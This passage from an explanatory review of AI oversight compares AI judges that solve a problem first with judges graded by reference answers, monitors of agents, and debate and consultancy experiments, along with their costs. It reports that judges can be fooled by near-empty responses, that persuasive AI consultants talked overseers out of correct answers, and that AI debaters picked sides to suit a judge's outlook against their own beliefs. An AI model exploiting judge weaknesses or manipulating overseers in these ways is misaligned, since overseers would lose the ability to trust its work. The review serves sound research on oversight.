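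Stored answers raised the correlation sharply on the chatbot-reply tasks. On creative writing, for example, it exceeded 0.8 for eight of the 11 judges. The judges were checking another model's verdict on which of two replies was better, so their stored answer was also a verdict (one reply, the other, or a tie), not a reply of their own. The study therefore shows that an AI judge can check a choice between two pieces of writing against its own choice, but not that writing its own travel post would help it grade someone else's.

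### When the judge's own answer is wrong

One problem in MT-Bench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, is to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's reference answers, and for this problem it dropped a minus sign, calculated an area of 0 and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The area is 3, so a judge that relies on this reference will reject every correct answer.

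In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked GPT-4's reference answers for all 40 of the benchmark's maths and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. They corrected these and added 160 questions on business and finance, with reference answers by human experts. Six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each response, and the researchers left out the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

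Five of the models then graded the responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human reference. In one test they marked single responses as correct or incorrect. In the other they picked the correct response from a pair in which only one was correct. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with the analysts' using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If two graders agree on a share *p*ₒ of cases and would agree on a share *p*ₑ by chance, kappa is 1 − (1 − *p*ₒ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0.

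The table shows kappa for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, when it chose between two responses.

| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Those GPT-4o answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Those GPT-4o answered wrongly | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

When GPT-4o's own answer was right, it was nearly as useful for grading as a human reference, but a wrong answer was apparently worse than no reference. GPT-4o got only about 30% of the questions wrong, so the gains outweighed the losses. The overall figure of 0.64 doesn't show how poorly it graded the hardest questions, where other models are also likely to need checking.

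On questions they had got wrong, all five judges were somewhat worse at choosing between two responses when they used their own answers. But when they marked single responses to the same questions, four of the five agreed more with the analysts using their own wrong answers than using no reference, although the margins of error are wide. Perhaps a judge that approves almost everything becomes stricter once it has any reference. If a question is hard enough for the judge to get wrong, many of the responses it then rejects will really be wrong. Being stricter can't help when the judge is choosing between two responses and one is always correct. If this explanation is right, an AI judge with a wrong reference can agree more with experts by rejecting wrong answers for no good reason.

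To isolate the effect of a bad reference, Krumdick and colleagues edited the human references to make them wrong. Judges then accepted few wrong responses but rejected many correct ones. References taken from unrelated questions did not have this effect, so judges were responding to the reference's content, not just its presence. Occasionally a judge identified the reference as wrong and overruled it.

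According to the study's abstract, a weaker judge with better references can outdo a stronger one. When marking single responses, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with its own. But when choosing between two responses, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Qwen 0.56. The quality of the reference matters a lot, but it does not always make up for a weaker judge.

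The reference doesn't have to come from a person. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges did about as well with its answers as references (0.61) as with human ones (0.69), and the difference could be due to chance. An organisation could therefore have an AI write a solution, have a person confirm it, and use it to grade many answers to the same question. But the person who confirms the solution is also an overseer, and reading it may sway them.

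Judges also accepted more wrong responses from themselves than from other models, and Krumdick and colleagues found that this bias was stronger when judges used reference answers they had generated than when they used none. When the judge and the AI are the same model, the judge's reference answer will often contain the mistake it is supposed to expose, because their errors are correlated.

The judges in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier. Current models solve far more questions of this kind, so fewer of their reference answers would be wrong. But a developer who uses AI judges to oversee the best models will want the judges to grade questions at the limit of what those models can do, where the judges' own answers will again be unreliable. Lin and colleagues advise using self-generated references only with judges that are accurate in the subject being graded.

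### Judges that overrule the reference

A judge can also cause problems by not following a reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judge models to grade by the wrong references. For each question, the judges saw one response that matched the reference and one that did not. A judge that followed the instructions would approve the first and reject the second, whatever its own answer to the question.

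On science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of responses correctly when given the original reference answers, but 49.8% when these were replaced with random answers to other questions. Half of the responses matched the reference, so it could have done as well by guessing. When the replacement was a plausible wrong answer, it graded 77.1% correctly. Most of the errors came from rejecting responses that matched the replacement.

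Newer models that reason at length before answering followed the reference more closely. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% with the random replacements. Qwen-3-30B's fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but the version that reasons first fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. Telling GPT-4o, an older model, to reason step by step increased its loss of accuracy on the random replacements from 49 points to 66. A more forceful instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss to 34 points.

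Overruling a reference is a failure in this experiment because the instructions forbid it. In real oversight, references can be wrong, as GPT-4's triangle was, and a judge that notices an error should probably report it. If the judge silently corrects the reference, a developer who has paid experts to write references unknowingly gets the judge's opinion instead of theirs.

A judge is least likely, however, to question a wrong reference when the mistake is its own. Lee and colleagues also tried replacing references with wrong answers that the judge itself had given to the same questions. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, because the reference no longer conflicted with the answer the judge would have given. A judge that solves the problem first will therefore tend to grade by its own answer, which is what a developer wants only when that answer is right.

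### What the judge sees when it compares

Once the judge has stored an answer, it may not need the rest of the prompt. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that compare responses with a reference answer during training. Removing the question from the prompt substantially reduced how often these judges accepted responses with no content, such as the single word "Solution". This may be because a judge that can't see the question has nothing to solve, and so is more likely to just compare the two texts. Removing the question won't suit every task, since a response such as "the second one" means nothing without it.

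Whether to show a judge the AI's reasoning is harder to decide, because the judge might spot a mistake in it or be taken in by it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten models judge answers with and without the reasoning. In one test, Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 500 factual questions and got 116 right. The table shows how four judges treated its answers. In each cell, the first figure is for judges that saw only the answer, and the second is for judges that also saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues give errors as shares of all answers, so the rates here are recalculated as shares of the wrong or correct ones. The last column, 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, is the advantage that correct answers would have in training.

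| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Advantage of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 0.46 → 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 0.62 → 0.48 |

The reasoning made Qwen3-8B accept nearly everything, and other small judges also accepted more answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became very good at catching wrong answers, but it also rejected 51 of the 116 correct ones, up from 11. It may have found faults in the reasoning behind answers that happened to be right. That would be a sensible reason to distrust an answer, but such rejections count as errors in the study because verdicts are scored only on whether the final answer is correct.

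As Tu and colleagues say, strong judges are more selective when they see reasoning, but only one of these three gave better training feedback as a result. Even strong judges accepted more wrong answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much more capable model than Qwen3-8B. When the researchers inserted true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, nearly all judges became more likely to reject the answer, and false statements had a larger effect. Judges evidently respond to both the accuracy of the reasoning and how smoothly it reads.

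This weakness is easy to miss on simple tasks. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of a set of school maths problems correctly. When it judged its own answers, seeing the reasoning raised its judging accuracy from 75% to 95%, because it approved 99% of them.

These judges had no stored answers, so the study did not test whether solving first would have protected them. The results do suggest showing weak judges only the AI's final answer, to compare with their own. For a strong judge, hiding the reasoning has a drawback, because comparing two solutions can reveal the step where they diverge. A developer could have the judge record whether the final answers match, and reveal the AI's reasoning only if they do not. The judge would then read the reasoning to explain a specific disagreement.

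### Training judges to solve the problem

The judges described so far were general-purpose models following a prompt, but developers can also train a model specifically to judge. RM-R1 and J1, both from 2025, learned through reinforcement learning to reason before giving a verdict. RM-R1 writes its own solution to a maths or coding problem and evaluates the candidate answers against it, and J1 often writes a reference answer as part of its reasoning. Both have the candidate answers in the prompt while they do this, as GPT-4 did when it copied mistakes from the answers to the maths questions, although training may have taught RM-R1 and J1 to resist such mistakes.

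Another way is to put the extra effort into training the judge, so that it can grade responses without solving the task first. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to score each response, alongside a model that sets tasks and a model that solves them. The judge learns from pairs of responses in which one is probably better because of how the models produced it. For example, the solver answers a task in one go, then answers it again after the task has been broken into smaller parts, and the judge learns to prefer the second response.

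The more careful response serves as a kind of reference, but the judge needs it only in training. Chu and colleagues report that their method beat the alternatives by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without them. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the alternatives got worse after two, and the researchers attribute this mainly to retraining the judge. Those scores measure the models that learned from the judge, not how many wrong answers the judge accepted. The more careful response also won't always be better, and the judge has no independent solution that could reveal when it isn't.

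### When there is no single answer

AI oversight increasingly concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software, files and websites. The AI model that checks their work is often called a monitor. Suppose an agent has to book a trip to a noon meeting in Lyon for less than €200. A monitor that solves the problem first might choose a 7:00 train. If the agent books a 7:30 train, the two solutions differ even though neither is wrong.

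The closest evidence on such tasks comes from news summaries, which can also be good in many ways. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied what AI judges saw when they looked for errors in text. A reference helped the judges on questions with a single answer but hindered them on news summaries. The researchers work at Hosho, a company with a commercial interest in AI evaluation.

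They measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. A judge that saw only the summary scored 0.565. With a correct reference summary beside it, the judge scored 0.552, so the reference did not help. Seeing the original article raised three judges' scores from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. But when a judge had both the article and the reference summary, its complaints lost 82% of the precision they had gained from the article.

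A plausible explanation is that judges treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. For example, two summaries can both be faithful to an article even if only one mentions the mayor's resignation. The references were correct, and a judge's own summary would presumably be no better as a standard.

This suggests that a monitor of agents should separate the parts of a task that have one right answer from the parts that do not. In the Lyon example, the monitor can work out in advance that the traveller must arrive before noon and spend less than €200, and it can calculate the total cost of the tickets before reading the agent's figure. But it has no reason to insist on a particular train. Similarly, if an agent repairs a program, a monitor can work out what the repaired program should output for a given input, but two good repairs may share hardly any code.

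The monitor's own plan may still help it decide what to investigate. If it can book the trip without opening the traveller's medical records, it should check why the agent opened them. The agent may have had an innocent reason, such as arranging a wheelchair, so the difference is a reason to investigate the work, not to reject it. Zheng, Lin, Krumdick and their colleagues did not test this use of solving first, since their judges only had to decide whether an answer was correct.

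The monitor also needs the materials the agent had. Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It was given three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply approved it all three times, because it was cautious and well written. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gave a price range. A monitor that solved this problem without the passages would have produced a price from memory, and might have rejected the reply without identifying what was wrong with it.

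A judge may not need all of the source materials. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source text found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. Telling the judge what requirements the text had to meet reduced false alarms the most. But most of the numerical predictions that the researchers recorded before the experiments turned out to be wrong, so these figures may not carry over to other tasks.

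A monitor that hasn't seen all the requirements does more damage when an agent acts on its complaints. In one experiment, a model revised its work in response to feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions. The share of requirements that the work met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without giving it any feedback, the share rose to 87% instead. The result was nearly as bad when the judge saw the user's request but not the additional constraints, as can easily happen if a company keeps its rules in a separate set of instructions. Such a monitor could solve the problem first, compare the two solutions carefully and still cause the agent to break a rule it had followed.

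## Judges of AI debates

An overseer who can't solve a problem may still be able to tell which of two arguments about it is better. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a form of oversight that relies on this. Two AI systems defend different answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller AI model, picks one.

### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

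Suppose a customer doesn't know how to work out what happened to the shop's price. One debater argues that the price is unchanged because the two changes cancel. The other argues that it is lower and works through the sum with a price of 100. Each debater reads the other's argument and replies, and after a few rounds the customer decides. The customer doesn't need to think of trying a specific price, because a debater has already done it.

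In the full proposal, developers train both debaters to win. This rewards honesty if lying is harder than refuting a lie and the judge can recognise a refutation.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The researchers assign the answer, which is wrong half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case for training on human ratings, in which the AI is often wrong and always argues its case. In open consultancy, the AI chooses the answer it argues for, which is much closer to ordinary oversight.

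### Where independence could enter

A judge can record an answer before the debate starts. This is the closest equivalent to solving the problem first, although the recorded answer may be only a guess.

An organisation can also avoid telling the judge which side the overseen AI favours. A judge who knows that one debater is defending the AI's real answer has a reason to defer to that answer before reading the arguments. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as someone who has no prior leaning and doesn't know which side the AI favours, but they doubt that real judges will often be in that position. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer together, and a critic then comments on the answer.

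Finally, the debaters can choose their answers without seeing each other's. If both choose the same one, their agreement is some evidence for it, though not much if they run on the same model and share its mistakes. Most experiments prevent such agreement by assigning opposite answers to two copies of one model. Many have the debaters write at the same time, so neither can tailor its opening argument to the other's. When debaters took turns in the experiments for *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), judges tended to favour the one who spoke second.

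The main argument for recording a judge's answer before the debate is that it shows what the debate changed. If a judge is right 70% of the time after reading debates, the debates may have helped, or the judge may have known most of the answers already. First answers also show whether a judge defers to the AI. A judge who weighs the arguments should abandon wrong answers more readily than correct ones, while a judge who follows the AI will abandon both whenever the AI disagrees.

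The argument against answering first is that it puts the judge on one debater's side, and people tend to give too little weight to answers other than their own. If the debaters can see the judge's answer, they can also tailor their arguments to it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that AI debaters that could choose a side tended to choose the one that suited the judge's described outlook, even when it conflicted with their own beliefs. An organisation that records judges' answers should therefore hide them from the debaters.

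### Debates about stories the judge can't read

The best-known debate experiments are designed so that the judge can't solve the problem alone. The debaters read a science-fiction story, and the judge, who can't see it, has to answer a question about it from their arguments and a few short quotations. This gap in knowledge stands in for the gap between a person and a much more capable AI.

It also makes the judge's first answer almost useless for catching mistakes. Michael and colleagues asked judges for a probability before each debate, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%. Researchers use these answers only as a baseline for how well judges would do without help.

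Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them from its debating team, as debaters and judges. The two debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously. After each round, the judge asked questions and gave a new probability, which the debaters could see. The judge also decided when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancies with a person. When GPT-4 argued instead, accuracy did not clearly differ (78% for debate and 80% for consultancy), apparently because GPT-4 used evidence badly and argued poorly for wrong answers.

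Because the judges had given a probability at the start, the researchers could calculate how much they learned, as the base-2 logarithm of the final probability of the correct answer divided by the initial one. A judge who moves from 50% to 80% on the correct answer gains 0.68 bits, and one who moves from 50% to 20% loses 1.32. Judges gained an average of 0.09 bits per round from human debates but only 0.01 from human consultancies. The consultancy average was this low despite 74% accuracy because the judges' confident mistakes cancelled nearly everything they had learned.

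In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used only AI debaters, with both people and AI models as judges. They also measured judges' accuracy when the judges saw only the question and the two possible answers.

| | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human judges and debaters | – | 74% | 84% |
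| Michael and colleagues, human judges, GPT-4 arguing | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges, AI debaters | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges and debaters | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the AI systems more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping the ones that another model found most convincing. AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. This matters for oversight because training an AI on a judge's approval also selects for persuasiveness.

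However, an AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 76% for one that read a debate about it instead. An overseer with access to the source and time to read it should probably do so.

### When nothing is hidden

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps judges who have all the materials. They used AI judges on nine sets of questions, including maths, logic and science. Three of the sets came with an article that the judge couldn't see, and the judge had all the materials for the other six.

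Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. When an article was hidden from the judges, they did better with a debate than without help, but worse than when they could read the article. When nothing was hidden, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with a debate than when they answered the question themselves. Answering directly also took an AI judge less computation than judging a debate.

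The researchers also tested open consultancy, and judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, one debater defends the answer that the model gives when asked directly and an opponent argues against it. Compared with open consultancy, the opponent made judges slightly more likely to reject the model's correct answers but much less likely to accept its wrong ones. Answering first had a similar effect in some of the experiments on AI advice. The judges in this study were all models from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers suspected that judging a debate was an unfamiliar task for them.

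### Judges who already have an opinion

In two more recent experiments, people judged claims about the real world, so their first answers contained some information. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Participants marked a claim as true or false and said how confident they were. They then questioned either two debaters or one consultant, all run on GPT-4o, and answered again.

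*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between two statements about a technology such as supersonic aircraft or quantum computers. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, made the arguments. Each person judged only one question, so earlier debates couldn't influence them. Both teams reported enough data to calculate how often judges abandoned correct first answers and how often they corrected wrong ones.

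| | Accuracy before and after | Correct first answers abandoned | Wrong first answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63% → 70% | 15% | 45% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61% → 60% | 31% | 46% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41% → 58% | 11% | 35% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51% → 49% | 44% | 41% |

In both experiments, debate did no better than consultancy at correcting judges' wrong answers, but judges who started with the correct answer were much more likely to keep it after a debate than after consultancy. This suggests that a persuasive AI can talk an overseer out of the right answer, and that a second AI arguing for that answer can help prevent this.

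Recording an answer first gives judges little protection in consultancy, where no second debater defends that answer. When a judge in the COVID-19 experiment started with the correct answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge switched to the wrong answer about half the time (71 of 140 sessions). Across all sessions in which the consultant was wrong, the share of judges who agreed with it rose from 39% before hearing it to 63% afterwards. When the consultant was right, the share who disagreed with it fell from 38% to 16%.

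If the judges' answers had been used as training feedback, their first answers would have given correct answers an advantage of 0.23, and their final answers an advantage of 0.21. The sessions took about 11 minutes each and did not improve the feedback. With debates, by contrast, the advantage rose from 0.26 to 0.40.

The gain in the experiment by Carro and colleagues is less secure than it looks. The debate group happened to start at 41% accuracy, worse than guessing, so even judges who chose at random after the debate would have improved. The difference in final accuracy between debate (58% of 92 people) and consultancy (49% of 80 people) could also easily be due to chance. But random choices would not explain why judges corrected wrong answers three times as often as they abandoned correct ones. Two other groups read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63%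 and from 50% to 54%, though neither rise was statistically significant.

Some evidence suggests that a firm first answer makes people harder to correct. In the COVID-19 debates, judges corrected 62% of their wrong answers when their initial confidence was low, 50% when it was moderate and 33% when it was strong. However, everyone in the experiment had recorded an answer, so this comparison of confidence levels doesn't show the effect of committing to one. The confident judges may also have differed from the others in many ways.

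Carro and colleagues also had AI judges answer before reading the debates, with mixed results. After reading them, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which may be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72% to 48%. Without recording Gemma's first answers, a developer would not have known that it did far better without the debates.

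Judges may also need to decide independently of one another. When groups of people read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes, their accuracy barely changed (63% before the discussion and 62% after). The researchers also tested three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which started near 50% accuracy because they had been given opposing beliefs about the topic. When the copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, because judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer even when their own was right.

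### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues tried a simpler kind of debate in a preliminary experiment before the study in which people researched GPT-4's answers. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and Lojban. Everyone first gave a probability for each answer, and these guesses were right 55% of the time. Half the participants then read an argument for each answer, written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Everyone could question GPT-3.5 freely before giving a final answer.

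Each participant answered four questions, chosen so that GPT-3.5 got exactly three right when asked directly. Participants who saw no prepared arguments had a final accuracy of 69%, significantly worse than the AI's 75%. Those who read arguments for both answers reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the AI's accuracy or clearly better than the other group's.

Reading both arguments made people move less towards the AI's answer, and they were right more often when that answer was wrong. But their final probabilities were worse on the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes (0.376 compared with 0.329; lower is better). Reading both sides may have helped them choose an answer but not judge how sure to be.

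Across both groups, people gave the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, GPT-3.5 switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in its responses or used the responses to work out the answer.

This debate had only one turn, since neither argument was written in reply to the other. Participants could also find out which side the AI favoured by pressing a button to ask it the original question. Any protection from reading both sides therefore had to last after they learned the AI's own answer a few minutes later.

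### The missing test

None of these experiments randomly assigned some judges to answer first and others to go straight to the arguments. Michael, Recchia, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues had every judge answer first, while Khan, Kenton and their colleagues measured unaided accuracy as a separate baseline. The experiments can show how a debate changes a judge's answer, but not whether answering first made the judge better or worse at judging.

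Even the first answers in these studies were mostly quick judgements. Carro and colleagues, for instance, told participants not to look anything up. A proper test would need one group that reads the debate immediately, one that guesses before reading it, and one that first works on the question with sources and writes down an answer with reasons. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of taking a side from the effect of knowing something about the problem.

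### Verifying without solving

A debate judge who can't solve the problem may choose the more persuasive argument rather than the correct one. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person can instead accept an AI's claim because it has passed a series of checks. The paper adapts interactive proofs, a method from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust.

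Suppose an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before questioning the AI, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's two talks do not overlap, so that the AI's answers can't influence what gets checked. The organiser then draws a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. One failure is enough to reject the schedule. If there are *J* requirements and at least one fails, each draw has at least a 1/*J* chance of exposing the problem, whatever the AI argues.

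The example explains the logic but doesn't show that the method saves work. With 50 requirements and a single conflict, the organiser would need 149 random draws to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%. Checking all 50 would be quicker and would be certain to find it. But either way, the organiser can check the schedule without being able to make one.

Random checks save work when each has a good chance of exposing a mistake. For example, a reviewer can check a claim that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table *C* by picking a random list *r* of zeros and ones and comparing *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. Multiplying a table by a list takes much less work than multiplying two tables. If *C* is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so a wrong table has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such checks.

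People also make mistakes while checking. If a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most *q*, and the reviewer performs it correctly with probability at least *c*, then the check passes a false claim with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

These limits multiply with each check, so false acceptances become rarer. But each check also gives the reviewer another chance to reject a correct claim by mistake. Zhang and colleagues compare five random checks with doing the whole multiplication, which amounts to solving the problem. With the error rates they assume, a reviewer using the random checks accepts at most 3.3% of wrong tables and at least 91% of correct ones. A reviewer doing the full multiplication accepts at most 6.2% of wrong tables and at least 94% of correct ones. If the full multiplication were easier than they assume, it would meet their targets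 for both kinds of error too.

The simulations involved no people, so real reviewers' error rates are unknown. The method also requires knowing the chance that each check will expose a false claim, which is rarely known for an argument in ordinary prose. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of a longer argument. The judges caught some of the invalid arguments, but they disagreed so much about individual steps that the combined verdict was unreliable.

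## What solving first costs

If an AI is asked for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 and answers 89 × 97, an overseer can check the answer with one multiplication. Solving the problem first, by trying each prime number in turn, would take 24 divisions and catch no error that the multiplication would miss. Reading the answer first does no harm here, because the overseer's expectations don't affect the product.

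Checking saves much less work when the mistake is an omission. Suppose someone asks an AI for every number whose square is five times the number itself. The AI writes *x*² = 5*x*, divides both sides by *x* and answers 5. An overseer can confirm that 5 works, and each line seems to follow from the last. The missing answer is 0, which the AI lost when it divided by *x*. Unless the overseer notices the mistake in that step, they have to solve the equation themselves to find the 0, which takes as long as solving it first.

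In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar omission in a much harder problem. They collected 200 solutions by three AI models to recent mathematics competition problems, and experts marked each of the 1,860 steps. One proof split the problem into cases but dealt with only one of them. An AI verifier approved the step, but the experts noticed the missing case. Although the experts had the official solutions to compare with, the marking took over 500 hours, or more than two and a half hours per solution, including several rounds of review.

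Each of the three models also judged the steps of its own solutions. On nearly every problem, it judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, and Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model that approved every step would be right about only the steps it had written correctly, and its two scores would be equal. A higher score for judging means only that the model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones, and it may still have missed many wrong steps.

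Weaker verifiers missed most of the wrong steps. Judging by its scores, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, approved 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. The best verifiers were roughly the models best at solving hard problems. So even if checking takes less work than solving, it may require much of the same skill.

### Time per case

In two of the experiments on AI advice, answering first added little time. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists spent a median of 152 seconds on each X-ray when they made a provisional diagnosis first, and 139 seconds when they saw the AI's output from the start. The averages were almost equal, at 189 and 191 seconds. The fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute and the slowest more than six, so a study of 19 people could easily miss a real difference. Those who diagnosed first rated the AI's help with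 speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues averaged 688 seconds per case when they worked alone before consulting the AI, and 631 seconds when they consulted it first. This difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11). Six physicians in the group assigned to work alone first had not followed the procedure, for example by giving the AI the case without their own answers. Leaving them out raised that group's average to 723 seconds and made the difference statistically significant (*p* = 0.016), but removing physicians from only one group meant the two groups were no longer a fair random split.

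Everyone in both studies had to do the whole task, so the extra minute or so per case is only the time added by hiding the AI's answer. It doesn't include any time added by solving a problem instead of reviewing an answer.

Short tasks also leave out much of the work of solving. The physicians received complete written cases, so they didn't have to question a patient or decide which tests to order. The radiologists saw a single image, but they reported that complex cases at work take 10 to 20 minutes. On longer tasks, an overseer who solves the problem has to find the information, work through it and write up the result, while a reviewer can start from the AI's finished answer.

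*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across 220 tasks from professional jobs, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task, by their own estimates, and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. At typical wages, doing the task costs $361 and reviewing costs $86. If comparing the expert's own answer with the AI's takes at most as long as a full review, solving first would add about five to seven hours per task. The review times don't show how many mistakes the reviewers caught.

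Researchers who combine the results of clinical trials must first copy figures out of the published reports, a step called data extraction. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* reports that Buscemi and colleagues compared two people extracting the same data independently with one person extracting it and another verifying it. Independent extraction took 49 minutes longer on average and reduced errors, with a reported difference of 21.7%. But the combined results of the trials hardly changed, so the extra accuracy may not have been worth the time for that purpose.

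Working independently can even take longer and find less. In a British lung-screening trial reported in *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, radiologists took 9.1 minutes per scan when they read it independently and 7.2 minutes when they started from a radiographer's findings. They found 77.5% of the nodules on their own and 90.8% with the radiographer's help, though their false alarms rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. The independent readers never saw the radiographer's findings, so they couldn't benefit from comparing the two readings, as an overseer who solved the problem first could. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* reports that in several studies, radiologists read faster when they saw an AI's results from the start, but performed minimally worse.

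### Staffing a second reading

In Norway's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) calculated how much time this independent work takes. The programme screened about 247,000 women in 2024. Allowing one minute per reading, the two readings together took 6.5 person-years, so the second reader accounted for about 3.3, or about 4.5% of the radiologists' total workload at the breast centres. The median recorded reading took only 25 seconds, but the researchers rounded up to allow for work that the system doesn't record.

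Radiologists also met to discuss the 7.2% of mammograms that at least one reader had flagged. These discussions took five minutes per mammogram, with an average of two and a half radiologists present, and added another 2.9 person-years. That is nearly as much time as the second reading took, although the meetings also covered mammograms that both readers had flagged.

False alarms can take even more staff time. Hovda and colleagues estimate that follow-up examinations took 6.2 person-years when 3.2% of women were recalled, and would take 10.8 if the share rose to 5.5%. That increase is larger than all the time spent on the second reading. An organisation that budgets only for the time overseers spend solving problems could badly underestimate the work created by the disagreements that follow.

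Even when a task takes only a minute, it can be hard to find enough people to do it twice. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes double reading difficult to sustain in several countries.

### Computing costs

When the overseer is an AI model, solving may cost no more than checking. A model that checks a solution carefully writes out its reasoning, and this can be as long as the solution or longer. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measure the cost of producing *S* solutions and checking each one *V* times as

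*S*(1 + *λV*),

where *λ* is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. They allowed checks as long as a solution for one model and twice as long for others. If a check is twice as long, writing one solution and checking it once costs as much as writing three solutions.

They then compared two ways of using a fixed amount of computing. A model could write many solutions and take the most common answer, or write fewer, check them and choose the one that scored best. In their main experiment, with a small model on competition maths, checking needed eight times as much computing to match the majority vote. It needed 128 times as much to beat the best result from voting by 3.8%.

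Whether another solution helps more than another check depends on how often the model is right. On a two-choice question that the model gets right 60% of the time, the majority answer from three independent solutions is right 64.8% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, and adding more solutions lowers that further. A good check can still pick out the correct answer when most solutions are wrong, but not when all of them are. Consistent with this, Singhi and colleagues found that checks helped most on the hardest problems, where they improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms. They also found that extra solutions stopped helping after about 128.

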